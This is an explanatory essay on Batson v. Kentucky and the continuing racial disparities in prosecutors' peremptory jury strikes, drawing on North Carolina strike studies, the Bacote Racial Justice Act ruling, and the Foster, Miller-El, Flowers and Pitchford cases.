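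If the judge concludes that the prosecutor's stated reason was a pretext, the strike fails. The U.S. Supreme Court let lower courts decide whether to reinstate the juror or start again with a new panel. If the judge believes the prosecutor, the strike stands. It also stands if the judge cannot tell whether the reason was genuine, because the defence bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

### Who is covered, and which strikes are still lawful

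Under *Batson*, a defendant could object only to strikes against people of his own race. *Powers v. Ohio* (1991) dropped that requirement, so a white defendant may object when a prosecutor strikes Black jurors. *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991) applied the rule to civil trials, as the O'Connor Institute's *Batson v. Kentucky* notes. *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992) applied it to strikes by criminal defendants, as Burger had predicted. *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994) extended it to strikes based on sex. The rule also covers ethnicity, and most courts to consider the question apply it to strikes against white jurors.

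Burger had warned that the majority's logic would let parties challenge strikes based on traits such as age, politics, occupation and number of children. The Supreme Court has not gone that far. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, some lower courts have extended the rule to religious affiliation and others to sexual orientation, so whether a lawyer may strike a juror on either of those grounds depends on where the trial takes place.

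Under the federal rule, a lawyer may still strike someone for being a teacher, being young, having served on a jury that acquitted, or folding their arms. The lawyer may also act on a hunch, and doesn't have to explain it if nobody objects.

Some lawful grounds for a strike are much more common in one racial group than another. In *State v. Holmes*, the Connecticut Supreme Court followed its earlier cases in holding that fear or distrust of the police is a neutral reason for a strike, and it upheld the conviction. But the court was troubled enough by the result to set up a task force on jury selection, and it asked for proposals that would remove the need to prove purposeful discrimination. A prosecutor has an obvious reason to worry about a juror who distrusts police witnesses. Yet if Black residents of a city have had more bad encounters with the police, strikes on this ground will remove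 more of them, even if the prosecutor applies it honestly to everyone.

### Strikes that nobody has to explain

Marshall noticed that a prosecutor can stay below the threshold for a prima facie case. He took his examples from Massachusetts and California, which had adopted tests much like *Batson*'s before 1986. In the Massachusetts case, the panel included three Black people and one Puerto Rican. The prosecutor had one removed for cause and struck the other three, and the courts still found no prima facie case. In the California case, the prosecutor struck the only two Black people on the panel, and again no prima facie case was found.

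This gap is serious because the threshold works worst for the groups that are easiest to remove. A panel of 24 drawn from a population that is 10 percent Black will include two or three Black people on average. A prosecutor can strike them all without creating much of a pattern, and a judge may reasonably say that two strikes could be chance.

Courts need not read the first step so strictly. The Constitution forbids even one strike based on race, and the National Association of Attorneys General notes that one strike may be enough for a prima facie case. But in *People v. Rhoades*, a death-penalty case, the California Supreme Court found no inference of discrimination even though the prosecutor had struck four Black women, who the defence said were all the Black prospective jurors. Justice Goodwin Liu, dissenting, complained that judges were thinking up reasons the prosecutor might have had.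 He added that in more than 30 years his court had not found a Batson violation in the strike of a Black juror. He suggested dropping the first step almost entirely, so that any objection would require the lawyer to explain the strike.

That seems an easy improvement, since giving a reason takes a minute and leaves a record for an appeal court to examine. But lawyers could then force their opponents to explain nearly every strike, which is close to what Burger feared.

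### Reasons that need not make sense

In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor had struck two Black men, saying that one had long, curly, unkempt hair and that both had moustaches and goatees. A federal appeals court held that these reasons were inadequate. It said that if a reason has no apparent bearing on whether someone can serve, the prosecutor must at least plausibly explain why it matters.

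The Supreme Court disagreed. As the National Association of Attorneys General recounts, it held that a legitimate reason at the second step need not make sense, so long as it does not deny equal protection. The explanation was race-neutral because people of any race can grow a beard. The dissent objected that the Court had quietly discarded *Batson*'s requirement that the reason relate to the case. The dissent also asked why "the juror had a beard" should be accepted if "I had a hunch" would not be.

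The majority answered that a judge can reject a silly reason, such as the beard story, as a pretext at the third step. In *Miller-El v. Cockrell* (2003), the Court later told judges to weigh how reasonable an explanation is and whether it fits accepted trial strategy. But *Purkett* changed what happens when the judge is unsure. A prosecutor with a feeble reason would have lost at the second step under the appeals court's approach, whereas now he passes it and the defence has to prove his real motive.

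Burger's fear that peremptory strikes would become challenges for cause did not come true. The reason required at the second step became so slight that almost the only lawyers who fail it are those who refuse to answer or admit discrimination. McMurdie and colleagues consider the ease of producing neutral-sounding reasons the test's central weakness.

### What the judge has to find

The outcome then depends on the third step, where the judge usually has little evidence. Marshall mentioned a prosecutor who said that a juror "never cracked a smile". If the judge wasn't watching the juror, nobody can check that claim. In a 2005 opinion that Halper and Kashner quote, Justice Stephen Breyer called second-guessing a prosecutor's instinct awkward and sometimes hopeless.

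Upholding the objection is also socially difficult, because the judge generally has to find that the lawyer gave a false reason in open court to hide a racial motive. In many courthouses, the same prosecutors regularly appear before the same judges. A judge may have worked well with a prosecutor for years and expect to keep doing so, while the struck juror is a stranger who has already been told she can leave. The judge may therefore be inclined to give the prosecutor the benefit of the doubt, and the burden of proof allows it.

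Appeals rarely correct for a trial judge's reluctance to disbelieve a fellow lawyer. The Supreme Court said in *Batson* that appeal courts should give great deference to the trial judge's finding, because that finding depends largely on whether the lawyer was believable. This deference is sensible in principle, since the trial judge, unlike the appeal judges, saw the lawyer's face.

### Bias the lawyer does not notice

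The test is meant to detect a discriminatory purpose, so it can fail even if everyone tells the truth. Marshall gave the example of a prosecutor who finds a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" but would not have thought so of a white juror who behaved the same way. The prosecutor reports his impression honestly, and the judge may share it. McMurdie and colleagues cite legal scholarship on how stereotypes can affect a strike by changing what a lawyer notices and how he interprets it. In the bus driver example, the prosecutor may have seen two people check their watches and remembered only one.

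In an experiment published in 2007, the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. Each participant had one strike left and had to choose which of two prospective jurors to remove. Both jurors had something in their background that might worry a prosecutor. The researchers varied which of the two was Black and kept the backgrounds the same. Participants were more likely to strike a given juror when he was Black. They mostly explained the choice by citing his background, and few mentioned race.

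Real strikes rarely allow such a clean comparison, because real jurors differ in more than race. The experiment cannot show whether the participants were hiding a motive or were unaware of it, and a role-play has none of the pressures of a trial. But the distinction between hidden and unconscious motives makes little difference to a judge at the third step. In both cases the lawyer offers a sensible reason that fits the facts, and the defence has no evidence against it unless a similar white juror happens to be on the same panel.

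### What appeal results can and cannot show

Few defendants win Batson claims on appeal. McMurdie and colleagues cite a 2010 report by the Equal Justice Initiative, a group that campaigns against racial discrimination in the courts. By then, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised Batson claims at trial and again on appeal, and no court had reversed a conviction on that ground. The report counted twelve reversals in Louisiana, ten each in Mississippi and Arkansas, and eight in Georgia, but success rates for those states can't be calculated without the number of claims. In Arizona, seven claims had succeeded on appeal, or 4.4 percent, according to a petition filed in 2021 by a working group that wanted to reform the test. That implies about 160 claims.

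A defender of *Batson* could reply that the rule can deter discrimination before any appeal. A prosecutor who knows he may have to explain a strike might leave a Black juror alone, and no court record would show it. If the judge upholds an objection during jury selection, the defendant has no reason to appeal the ruling. Some claims are also bound to be weak, since a defence lawyer risks almost nothing by objecting and a client facing a long sentence will want every possible ground of appeal.

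All of this is plausible, so 4.4 percent is a poor estimate of how often lawyers discriminate. The figure measures how often appeal judges, who are required to defer to the trial judge, overturn a trial judge who believed the prosecutor. A low rate could mean that most claims are weak or that many are sound but hard to prove. Tennessee's record is harder to explain by weak claims alone, because trial judges would have had to be right more than 100 times in a row.

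Strike rates are a better test of deterrence. If the rule had stopped racial strikes, prosecutors should now remove Black and other panel members at similar rates, unless their lawful reasons apply more often to one group. A study of North Carolina capital trials after *Batson*, cited by McMurdie and colleagues, found that prosecutors struck 53 percent of eligible Black panel members and 26 percent of the others. The gap is still large, but the rate for Black panel members is well below the 87 percent in Marshall's figures for Dallas. This drop is only weak evidence that *Batson* deterred racial strikes, because the Dallas figures cover felony trials in one Texas county and the North Carolina figures cover capital trials.

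## Strike records and prosecutors' notes in North Carolina, Georgia and California

The North Carolina strike rates come from *A Stubborn Legacy* (2012), by Grosso and O'Brien, two law professors at Michigan State University. They examined jury selection in 173 capital cases, covering nearly everyone on the state's death row in July 2010. They counted only people the prosecutor had a chance to strike, which excluded anyone the judge had removed for cause and anyone who came up after the prosecutor had run out of strikes. Among the remaining 7,400 people, prosecutors struck 636 of the 1,208 who were Black (52.6 percent) and 1,592 of the 6,185 known to be of other races (25.7 percent).

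The results depend on recording each person's race correctly. Grosso and O'Brien took it from the person's own questionnaire for 62 percent of the panel members and from the trial record for another 7 percent. For the rest, their staff searched voter rolls and other public records, mostly without knowing whom the lawyers had struck. The staff tested this method on 1,897 people whose race the researchers already knew. They couldn't determine race with enough confidence for 13 percent of these people, but they were right about 98 percent of the others.

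The gap hardly changed in twenty years. In the average trial from 1990 to 1994, prosecutors struck 57 percent of Black panel members and 26 percent of the others. From 2005 to 2010, they struck 56 and 25 percent. These figures show no sign that *Batson* was slowly changing prosecutors' habits. The *Dallas Morning News* found a similar disparity in felony trials from 2002, in which Dallas prosecutors were still rejecting Black panel members at more than twice the rate of white ones.

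The North Carolina sample is limited to defendants who received a death sentence. If removing Black jurors makes a death sentence more likely, the racial gap in strike rates across all capital trials would be smaller than the one Grosso and O'Brien measured.

### Strikes by the defence

Defence lawyers also strike by race, but in the opposite direction from prosecutors. *The Use of Peremptory Challenges in Capital Murder Trials* (Baldus, Woodworth and colleagues, 2001) covers 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia over seventeen years. Prosecutors struck 51 percent of Black panel members and 26 percent of comparable non-Black members, while defence lawyers struck 26 percent of Black members and 54 percent of comparable non-Black members. Grosso and O'Brien describe a study by Mary Rose of thirteen non-capital felony trials in North Carolina, in which the defence used 87 percent of its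 strikes on white people, who made up 68 percent of the panels.

The prosecution's and defense's strikes followed nearly opposite racial patterns, which suggests that both sides acted on the belief that Black jurors are less likely to convict. Simple hostility is therefore a less complete explanation of the prosecutors' strikes, but under *Batson* the belief does not excuse either side.

If the two sides' strikes offset each other, the average jury may look much like the panel. In *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), Diamond, Peery and colleagues found this pattern in the civil trials mentioned earlier, where strikes had no overall effect on jury makeup.

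An average over many trials can hide what happens in each one. For example, two trials might each have six strikes a side and a panel of 24 that includes six Black people. In the first, the prosecution strikes all six Black people and the defence strikes six white people, so the jury is all white. In the second, both sides strike only white people, so the jury has six Black members. The average is three Black jurors out of twelve, which matches the Black share of the panels even though one defendant faced an all-white jury.

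The defence's strikes could not help the defendant, because no Black panel members remained to fill the seats those strikes opened. Even when the two sides' strikes offset each other, this does not help the people removed because of their race.

Diamond and colleagues found that jury size, unlike the strikes, substantially affected minority representation. Chance alone would produce some difference. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population, 26 percent of randomly drawn six-person juries will have no members from it, compared with 7 percent of twelve-person juries.

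### The Racial Justice Act and Hasson Bacote

Strike counts from other trials are of little use to a defendant under *Batson*, because he has to prove what one prosecutor intended in one trial. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to overturn a death sentence based on statistics about race, though it suggested that legislatures might consider such evidence. North Carolina's legislature did so in 2009, when it passed the Racial Justice Act.

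Under the Act, a defendant on death row could win by showing that race had probably been a significant factor in strikes across his county, prosecutorial district, judicial division or the whole state. Statistics alone could be enough. He did not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or that race had affected his own jury. A successful claim only reduced his sentence to life without parole, a smaller remedy than the new trial that follows a successful Batson claim.

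Legislators had good reason to think the existing rule wasn't working. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know Jury Selection and the Death Penalty*, the state's appeal courts had decided 114 Batson cases on the merits by 2016 and had never found a violation where the prosecutor gave a reason for striking a juror of colour.

Marcus Robinson, the first defendant to get a hearing on strikes under the Act, won in April 2012. That July the legislature narrowed the Act to require proof of discrimination in the defendant's own case, and in 2013 it repealed the Act. In 2020 the North Carolina Supreme Court held that the repeal could not apply to claims that defendants had already filed.

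Hasson Bacote, a Black man, brought one of these claims. A Johnston County jury had convicted him of murder in 2009, after prosecutors struck six of the eight Black panel members they could have struck. His lawyers objected to all six strikes, and each time the trial judge asked for reasons and accepted them. Bacote filed his claim under the Act in 2010 and waited fourteen years for a hearing. Judge Wayland Sermons ruled in his favour in the Johnston County Superior Court's *Order Granting Relief Under the Racial Justice Act* (2025).

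The statewide strike rates in the table come from Grosso and O'Brien's 2012 article, and the other rows come from the order.

| Trials | Black panel members the prosecution could strike | Share of them struck | Share of others struck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Carolina, 173 capital cases | 1,208 | 52.6% | 25.7% |
| Prosecutorial District 11 | 72 | 51.4% | 28.1% |
| Johnston County | 37 | 54.1% | 28.5% |
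| Bacote's trial | 8 | 75.0% | 22.9% |

Sermons accepted the claims about the county and the district but rejected the statewide one, saying that the statewide study lacked "precision and trustworthiness". He had some grounds for the distinction, although the local figures came from the same researchers and methods and covered far fewer people. Grosso and O'Brien had collected detailed information about panel members in all the county and district cases, but only for a sample of about a quarter of those statewide.

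Other evidence concerned the lead prosecutor, Gregory Butler. In the eight capital cases he tried, the prosecution struck Black panel members at an average of 3.2 times the rate of others. The ratio was about twice as high when the defendant was Black as when he was white. In one of these trials, Butler compared two Black defendants to "predators of the African plain".

The order is hard to follow in places. Sermons wrote that the study could not establish that race caused the strikes, because it was based only on observing what lawyers had done, but he later wrote of "a strong causal association between race and strike decisions".

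He also noted that 35 of the 176 juries in the updated study were all white, and that another 40 had only one juror of colour. However the defence used its own strikes, they did not keep these juries mixed. About 82 percent of the people the lawyers could strike were white. If every panel had that mix and jurors were seated at random, about 9 percent of juries would be all white, compared with the actual 20 percent. Part of the difference must come from counties with few Black residents, so strikes do not explain all of it.

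The ruling did not change Bacote's sentence, because Governor Roy Cooper had already commuted it to life without parole in December 2024. Newsday reported that the ruling could still help other people on death row. In April 2025 the state asked the North Carolina Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the commutation had left nothing to decide (Poggio, 2025, *NC Fights Bias Finding In Death Row Case After Clemency*). Bacote replied that the state had no right to appeal.

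### Lawful reasons that are more common in one group

Prosecutors can reply to all of these counts that Black panel members may differ from others in ways that a lawyer may lawfully consider. In capital cases, one large difference is in support for the death penalty. In a 2003 Gallup poll that Grosso and O'Brien cite, 67 percent of white respondents supported it, compared with 39 percent of Black respondents.

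Judges remove people for cause if they would never vote for a death sentence, and this excludes Black panel members at a higher rate than white ones. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that in eleven capital jury selections in Wake County, North Carolina, these removals excluded 27 percent of Black panel members and 12 percent of white ones. Peremptory strike rates don't count these people, but they do count people with milder doubts about the death penalty, whom a prosecutor may strike.

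Grosso and O'Brien first dropped from their analysis everyone who had expressed any reservation about the death penalty. Among those who remained, prosecutors struck 44.5 percent of Black panel members and 20.8 percent of the others. Grosso and O'Brien then also dropped people who were unemployed, who knew someone involved in the trial, or who had been accused of a crime or had a close relative who had. The rates fell to 39.7 and 19.0 percent, still a ratio of about two to one.

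They then recorded about 65 characteristics for a random sample of 1,753 panel members and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of race with the other characteristics held constant. Reservations about the death penalty had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of a strike by more than eleven. Being Black multiplied the odds by 2.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.71 to 3.58.

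Grosso and O'Brien wrote that a Black panel member was more than twice as likely to be struck, but that overstates the result because their figure was a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Nandita Mitra, a biostatistician who testified for Bacote, converted it to a ratio of probabilities and got 1.62. Her own method gave 1.58, and Fan Li, the state's statistician, got 1.45.

Before any adjustment, the ratio was 2.03, so the lawful differences that the researchers measured seem to explain about 40 to 55 percent of the excess. But even the state's own expert found a large gap that those differences don't explain. A rough calculation from the adjusted ratios suggests that 200 to 240 of the 636 strikes against Black panel members would not have happened if race had made no difference. That is slightly more than one per trial, though the statistics can't be used to identify which strikes these were.

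Li thought the rest of the gap might come from differences between lawyers and cases, and from jurors' posture, tone and eye contact, which transcripts rarely record. She calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully explain her figure of 1.45 if it were 2.3 times as common among Black panel members as among others and also made a strike 2.3 times as likely.

Sermons concluded that even a factor as strong as reservations about the death penalty would not be enough. By the formula behind Li's calculation, he was right, but only narrowly, since a second factor of that strength could at worst lower her ratio to about 1.06. But it is hard to think of a factor that would matter so much to prosecutors and never come up in the questioning.

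Adjusting for a juror's demeanour could also hide discrimination because, as Marshall warned, a lawyer's impression of that demeanour may itself depend on the juror's race.

The experts also disagreed about whether to adjust for views on the death penalty. Mitra argued that the experience of being Black may lead someone to doubt the death penalty, so adjusting for those doubts removes part of the effect of race. Without that adjustment, she put the ratio at 1.75. The lower figures estimate how differently prosecutors treated people with similar views, which is what matters under *Batson*, while the 1.75 ratio better measures how much more often Black citizens lose their seats, whatever the reason.

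In *State v. Tucker* (2023), a Batson case, the North Carolina Supreme Court dismissed an earlier version of the study as having no probative value. The court objected that the study counted strikes in cases where no court had found discrimination. That objection seems circular, because a study limited to strikes that courts had already found discriminatory could never reveal discrimination they had missed.

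### Ready-made reasons

Bacote's lawyers also introduced as evidence materials from "Top Gun" courses, which trained North Carolina prosecutors in jury selection after *Batson*. One handout, headed "Batson Justifications", listed neutral reasons that a prosecutor could offer for a strike, including a juror's clothes, physical appearance, age, attitude and body language, as well as evasive or one-word answers. A prosecutor could have used the last of these reasons to justify striking the bus driver in the earlier example, who answered politely and briefly.

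A list like this does not prove bad faith, since an honest lawyer with a sound impression of a juror may struggle to put it into words when the judge suddenly asks for a reason. But someone wrote these reasons before any prosecutor had met the juror, and an appeal court cannot check several of them from a transcript.

Some advice to prosecutors elsewhere was more open. In a 1986 training video, the Philadelphia prosecutor Jack McMahon stressed the importance of striking "blacks from low-income areas" and Black people who were "real educated".

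Notes from North Carolina prosecutors suggest how a neutral reason can serve as a proxy for race. The Death Penalty Information Center's *He Looks a Little Like the Defendant* reports that Sermons cited examples from 18 other counties. Some prosecutors had marked jurors by neighbourhood, attendance at a historically Black college or use of Black-owned media. Adjusting for these traits in a statistical analysis would make the racial gap in strikes look smaller, even though the prosecutors were using them to identify Black jurors.

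### The marked lists in Foster v. Chatman

A prosecutor's notes can sometimes show which strikes in a trial were discriminatory, which statistics cannot do. In 1987 Timothy Foster, a Black man, went on trial in Rome, Georgia, for killing an elderly white woman. The prosecutors struck all four Black people left on the panel and gave race-neutral reasons. The trial judge accepted the reasons, an all-white jury sentenced Foster to death, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the conviction and sentence.

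Years later, Foster's lawyers used Georgia's open-records law to obtain parts of the prosecution's file. *Justices See Racial Bias in Selecting White Jury* (Liptak, 2016) reported that the prosecutors had marked the names of Black panel members with a B and highlighted them in green. On a list headed "definite NO's", the first five of the six names belonged to Black people. The prosecutors had also ranked three Black panel members in case "it comes down to having to pick one of the black jurors", as one note put it. These last details come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foster v. Chatman*, which adds that the lists had circulated through the district attorney's office.

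Georgia argued that the prosecutors tracked race only to answer a *Batson* objection. They had some reason to, since *Batson* was about a year old and a lawyer needs to know which jurors are Black to show that he treated them fairly. But this does not explain why nearly everyone on the list of definite strikes was Black.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–1 for Foster in 2016, finding that at least two of the strikes were based on race. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the fact that the prosecutors' explanations in court had shifted and some were untrue. The prosecutors had likened the crime of one juror's son to Foster's, but the son had received a suspended sentence for stealing hubcaps, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules that prosecutors intentionally kept blacks off jury* (2016).

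The hubcap theft alone might have cast doubt on that reason in 1987, but the judge who had to decide whether to believe the prosecutors had never seen their lists. It took almost thirty years and a public-records request to show that Foster's objection was sound. Few defendants will obtain such evidence, because prosecutors need not write down a racial motive, and any notes may stay in a closed file or disappear.

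### Alameda County's index cards

In 2024, a deputy district attorney in Alameda County, California, found handwritten notes on jury selection in the old case file of Ernest Dykes, who had been on death row since the 1990s for murdering a nine-year-old boy during an attempted robbery. The two sides were negotiating a new sentence at the time. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office gave the notes to the defence, according to its *U.S. Federal Judge Directs Alameda County District Attorney’s Office to Review all* (2024).

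The notes covered Black and Jewish panel members. One prosecutor wrote of a man that he "liked him better than any other Jew, but no way", and added "Must kick". According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Focus on Race*, a Black woman was described on another card as a "Short, Fat, Troll". The prosecutor wrote that a second Black woman said race was no issue, "but I don't believe her".

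KQED reported in *Allegations of Prosecutorial Bias Spark Review of Death Penalty Convictions* that prosecutors apparently struck Black and Jewish jurors because they believed these jurors were more likely to oppose the death penalty. On a card quoted in The Forward's *Jews were excluded from California county’s death penalty juries for decades*, a prosecutor described a banker as a nice, thoughtful man who would never be a strong leader for a death sentence, and noted his Jewish background. A prosecutor may lawfully strike someone who has doubts about the death penalty, and can ask jurors about those doubts during voir dire. These prosecutors seem to have treated group membership as evidence of a juror's views. Even if opposition to the death penalty is more common in a group, that does not make every strike against its members lawful.

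Defence lawyers first made these allegations in 2005. In April 2024 Vince Chhabria, the federal judge overseeing Dykes's case, called the notes strong evidence when considered with evidence from other cases, and directed the district attorney to review all the county's death sentences. The review covered 34 convictions. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that 18 people have since received lesser sentences and 16 cases are pending.

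In June 2024, two months after Chhabria's order, the California Supreme Court voted five to two to uphold the death sentence of Giles Nadey, another Alameda County defendant. CalMatters (2024) reported that the majority relied on jury questionnaires and the prosecutor's questions, and found the prosecutor's reasons for the strikes "inherently plausible". Those reasons may well have been genuine, but courts had also accepted the reasons Foster's prosecutors gave before their file was disclosed.

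The Alameda County litigation was still continuing at the end of 2025. That December, the Daily Journal's *Alameda County jury bias scandal returns in death row appeal* (2025) described a new appeal of a 1989 murder conviction.

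## Proving discrimination in Miller-El, Flowers and Pitchford

Foster won because his lawyers eventually obtained the prosecutors' lists. A defendant without such lists has to prove the motive from the trial itself, using the prosecutors' strikes, the questions they asked and the jurors they kept. Thomas Miller-El, Curtis Flowers and Terry Pitchford, all Black men on death row, each took such a claim to the U.S. Supreme Court and won, though Pitchford has not yet had a ruling on whether the strikes were based on race.

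### Miller-El and the Dallas prosecutors

A Dallas County jury convicted Miller-El in 1986 of a murder during a robbery. His panel had 108 members, 20 of them Black. Nine of the 20 were excused for cause or by agreement, the prosecutors struck ten, and one served. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court called chance an unlikely explanation for striking ten of the eleven Black panel members who remained.

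Miller-El's trial ended shortly before the Court decided *Batson*, so his lawyers had first tried to meet the much harder test in *Swain* by collecting evidence about the whole Dallas prosecutors' office. The evidence included a manual from the 1960s that told prosecutors to keep Black people and other minorities off juries "no matter how rich or well-educated", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Challenging Peremptories*. The office had stopped using the manual by 1986. A Texas court later held a *Batson* hearing and found that all this evidence did not even amount to a prima facie case. The U.S. Supreme Court noted when the case first reached it in 2003 that the Texas court had also said it would have believed the prosecutors' reasons anyway.

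Some of the evidence concerned what happened before any strike. Texas let either side ask for a jury shuffle, in which the cards bearing the panel members' names are shuffled to change the order in which the lawyers question them. Anyone the lawyers had not reached by the end of the week went home, so people at the back of the line were unlikely to serve. At the start of one week, the first four people in line were Black. The prosecutors asked for a shuffle, which moved those four to the back. The defence then shuffled and brought Black panel members to the front again. The prosecutors asked for another shuffle, but the judge refused.

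A party does not have to give a reason for a shuffle, and *Batson* does not cover shuffles because they remove nobody. The Supreme Court still treated the shuffles as evidence of the prosecutors' motives for their strikes.

The prosecutors also used different scripts before asking panel members about the death penalty. Most white members heard a bland account of how a capital trial works, while about half of the Black members heard a graphic description of Miller-El strapped to a gurney and injected until he was dead. People who heard the graphic script were more likely to express doubts, which are a lawful reason for a strike. Texas said the prosecutors had saved that script for people whose questionnaires already showed reservations. The majority checked the questionnaires and found that race better predicted which script was used, because most of the non-Black panel members with reservations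 had heard the bland version.

The prosecutors also asked panel members about the minimum sentence for murder, which was five years. They told 94 percent of white panel members the minimum before asking whether they could impose it. They told only 12.5 percent of the Black panel members they questioned on the subject, and asked the others to name the lowest sentence they would consider. An answer such as "twenty years" gave the prosecutors a ground for removing that person.

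### Comparing Billy Jean Fields with the jurors who stayed

The majority gave more weight to comparative juror analysis than to the strike count.

Billy Jean Fields, a Black man, looked like an ideal juror for the prosecution. He said that the state acts on God's behalf when it executes someone, and that he could vote for a death sentence. He also said that anyone could be rehabilitated. The prosecutor struck him and told the judge that Fields would vote for death only if he thought the defendant was beyond rehabilitation.

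Fields had not said that. When the defence pointed this out, the prosecutor did not defend his account. He kept the strike and gave a new reason, that Fields's brother had a criminal record. He had asked Fields almost nothing about the brother during voir dire, which suggests the record had not worried him much.

Sandra Hearn, a white woman, had said she believed in the death penalty if a criminal could not be rehabilitated and kept committing the same type of crime. Her view was close to the one the prosecutor had wrongly attributed to Fields, yet the prosecutors accepted her.

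Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the jurors being compared differed in too many other ways. That objection applies to every such comparison, since two jurors who share one trait will differ in many others. The majority answered that a defendant who had to find an identical white juror could never win. It did not say how alike two jurors must be, so a later judge who prefers to believe the prosecutor can usually find a difference.

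Miller-El won by six votes to three. Breyer, who agreed with the result, counted 17 years of litigation, 8 judicial proceedings and 23 judges. Greenhouse (2005) reported in *Supreme Court Rules for Texan on Death Row* that Breyer used the case to argue against peremptory strikes themselves. A month later, prosecutors announced that they would try Miller-El again, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

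### Six trials of Curtis Flowers

In 1996 someone killed four people in a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi. Doug Evans, the district attorney, tried Flowers for the murders six times. The Mississippi Supreme Court overturned the first three convictions, the third because Evans had struck jurors because of their race. The next two juries could not agree on a verdict, and the sixth convicted Flowers in 2010 and sentenced him to death.

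Over the six trials, Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black panel members he could have struck, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row* (2026). The count leaves out the fifth trial, for which no information on race was available, and includes a strike that the judge disallowed. The juries that convicted Flowers had at most one Black member, while the two that deadlocked had five and three. Six trials are too few to show that the jury's racial makeup decided the outcome, but they suggest why a prosecutor might have cared so much about that makeup.

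At the sixth trial, Evans struck five of the six Black panel members he could have struck. The prosecution asked those five people 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and asked the eleven white jurors who served 12, or about one each. In the earlier example of the bus driver, the prosecutor aroused suspicion by asking a Black juror too little. Asking too much can also arouse suspicion, because a lawyer who asks someone 29 questions will probably find something to object to, and he will not find the same thing in a white juror he never asked.

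Some follow-up questions were legitimate. Carolyn Wright, one of the five, had worked at the same shop as Flowers's father, and the furniture store had once sued her over a debt. Those are better reasons than most prosecutors offer, and Thomas, again dissenting, found them sufficient. But nearly everyone in a small town knows people connected with a local murder. Wright knew 34 of the people involved, and Pamela Chesteen, a white bank teller, knew 31, including members of Flowers's family. The prosecution accepted Chesteen without asking her about those relationships.

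In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the combination of the history of the earlier trials, the five strikes, the unequal questioning and the comparison between Wright and the white jurors, without saying that any of these would have been enough alone. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but stressed how unusual the case was. It was unusual because hardly any defendant can show how the same prosecutor picked several earlier juries for the same crime. The state dropped the charges in 2020.

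### The strike records from Evans's district

In 2018 APM Reports, an investigative journalism group, published an analysis of strikes across Evans's district. Its reporters searched courthouse files for trials from 1992 to 2017 and found usable records for 225 of them, covering more than 6,700 people called for jury service. Prosecutors struck 50 percent of eligible Black panel members and 11 percent of eligible white ones.

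For trials with a surviving transcript, the reporters also recorded what panel members had said during voir dire. Whitney DeCamp and Elise DeCamp used these records in *It's Still about Race* (2020) to compare Black and white panel members with similar characteristics. The odds of a prosecution strike were 4.51 times as high for the Black members. If prosecutors struck 11 percent of the white members, that ratio would mean they struck about 36 percent of comparable Black members, a little over three times the rate. Grosso and O'Brien estimated an odds ratio of 2.48 for North Carolina.

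Transcripts mostly exist for cases that someone appealed, so the trials in the second analysis may not be typical. The figures also cover everyone in Evans's office. Still, the gap is too wide to explain easily by lawful differences between jurors. The Supreme Court did not need these data in *Flowers* because it had the history of Flowers's own trials. A defendant whom Evans tried only once would have needed them but could hardly have spent months searching courthouses before objecting to a strike.

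### Pitchford and the missing third step

In 2004 Pitchford, who was 18, and a 16-year-old friend robbed a grocery store near Grenada, Mississippi. The friend shot and killed the owner and received a 20-year sentence after a plea agreement. Evans sought the death penalty for Pitchford, who had also fired a gun. The two sides disputed whether Pitchford had aimed at the owner. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for Black death row inmate from Mississippi* (2026) noted that the judge, Joseph Loper, later presided over the last two Flowers trials.

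Grenada County was about 40 percent Black, and 40 Black residents reported for jury service. The Equal Justice Initiative says that 35 of them had left the panel before Evans used a strike, including 30 removed for cause, mostly because of their views on the death penalty. Removals for cause therefore eliminated far more Black panel members than Evans's strikes did, and *Batson* does not apply to such removals.

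The remaining panel had 36 white people and five Black people. Evans used seven strikes, four of them on Black panel members, and he had written "W" or "B" beside the names on his list, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row*. If he had chosen seven of those 41 people at random, the chance of striking at least four Black members would have been about 1 in 600.

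Pitchford's lawyers objected. Loper agreed they had a prima facie case and asked Evans for his reasons. Evans said one person had come back 15 minutes late and had a history of mental problems, and two had brothers convicted of violent offences. He said the fourth had no opinion on the death penalty and, like Pitchford, was young, unmarried and a father. Loper declared each reason race-neutral and went straight on to the defence's strikes (*Pitchford v. Cain*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

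The trial judge never reached the third step, asking whether the reasons were true. At that step, the defence might have asked whether Evans had kept white jurors who also had convicted relatives.

At the end of jury selection, the defence lawyers said they wanted to reserve their Batson objection. Loper replied, "I think you already made those, and they are clear in the record." He then said all the reasons were race-neutral and he found no violation. Jury selection and opening arguments took place on the same day, 6 February 2006, and the jury sentenced Pitchford to death three days later.

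### Whether Pitchford had given up his argument

After the trial, Pitchford's lawyers moved for a new one, alleging in one sentence of the motion that Evans had kept white people in similar circumstances to the Black people he struck. Loper denied the motion. On appeal, Pitchford compared the jurors in detail, but in 2010 the Mississippi Supreme Court held that he had waived the argument by not making it during jury selection. Two justices dissented and would have found Evans's reasons pretextual. Three years earlier, the same court had overturned Flowers's third conviction because of Evans's strikes.

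A waiver rule is sensible because it encourages the defence to compare jurors on the spot, when the prosecutor can explain the difference while he still remembers it and the judge can reseat the struck juror. If the defence lawyer says nothing until the client has lost, that chance is gone. The U.S. Supreme Court accepts such rules in Batson cases and lets states write their own.

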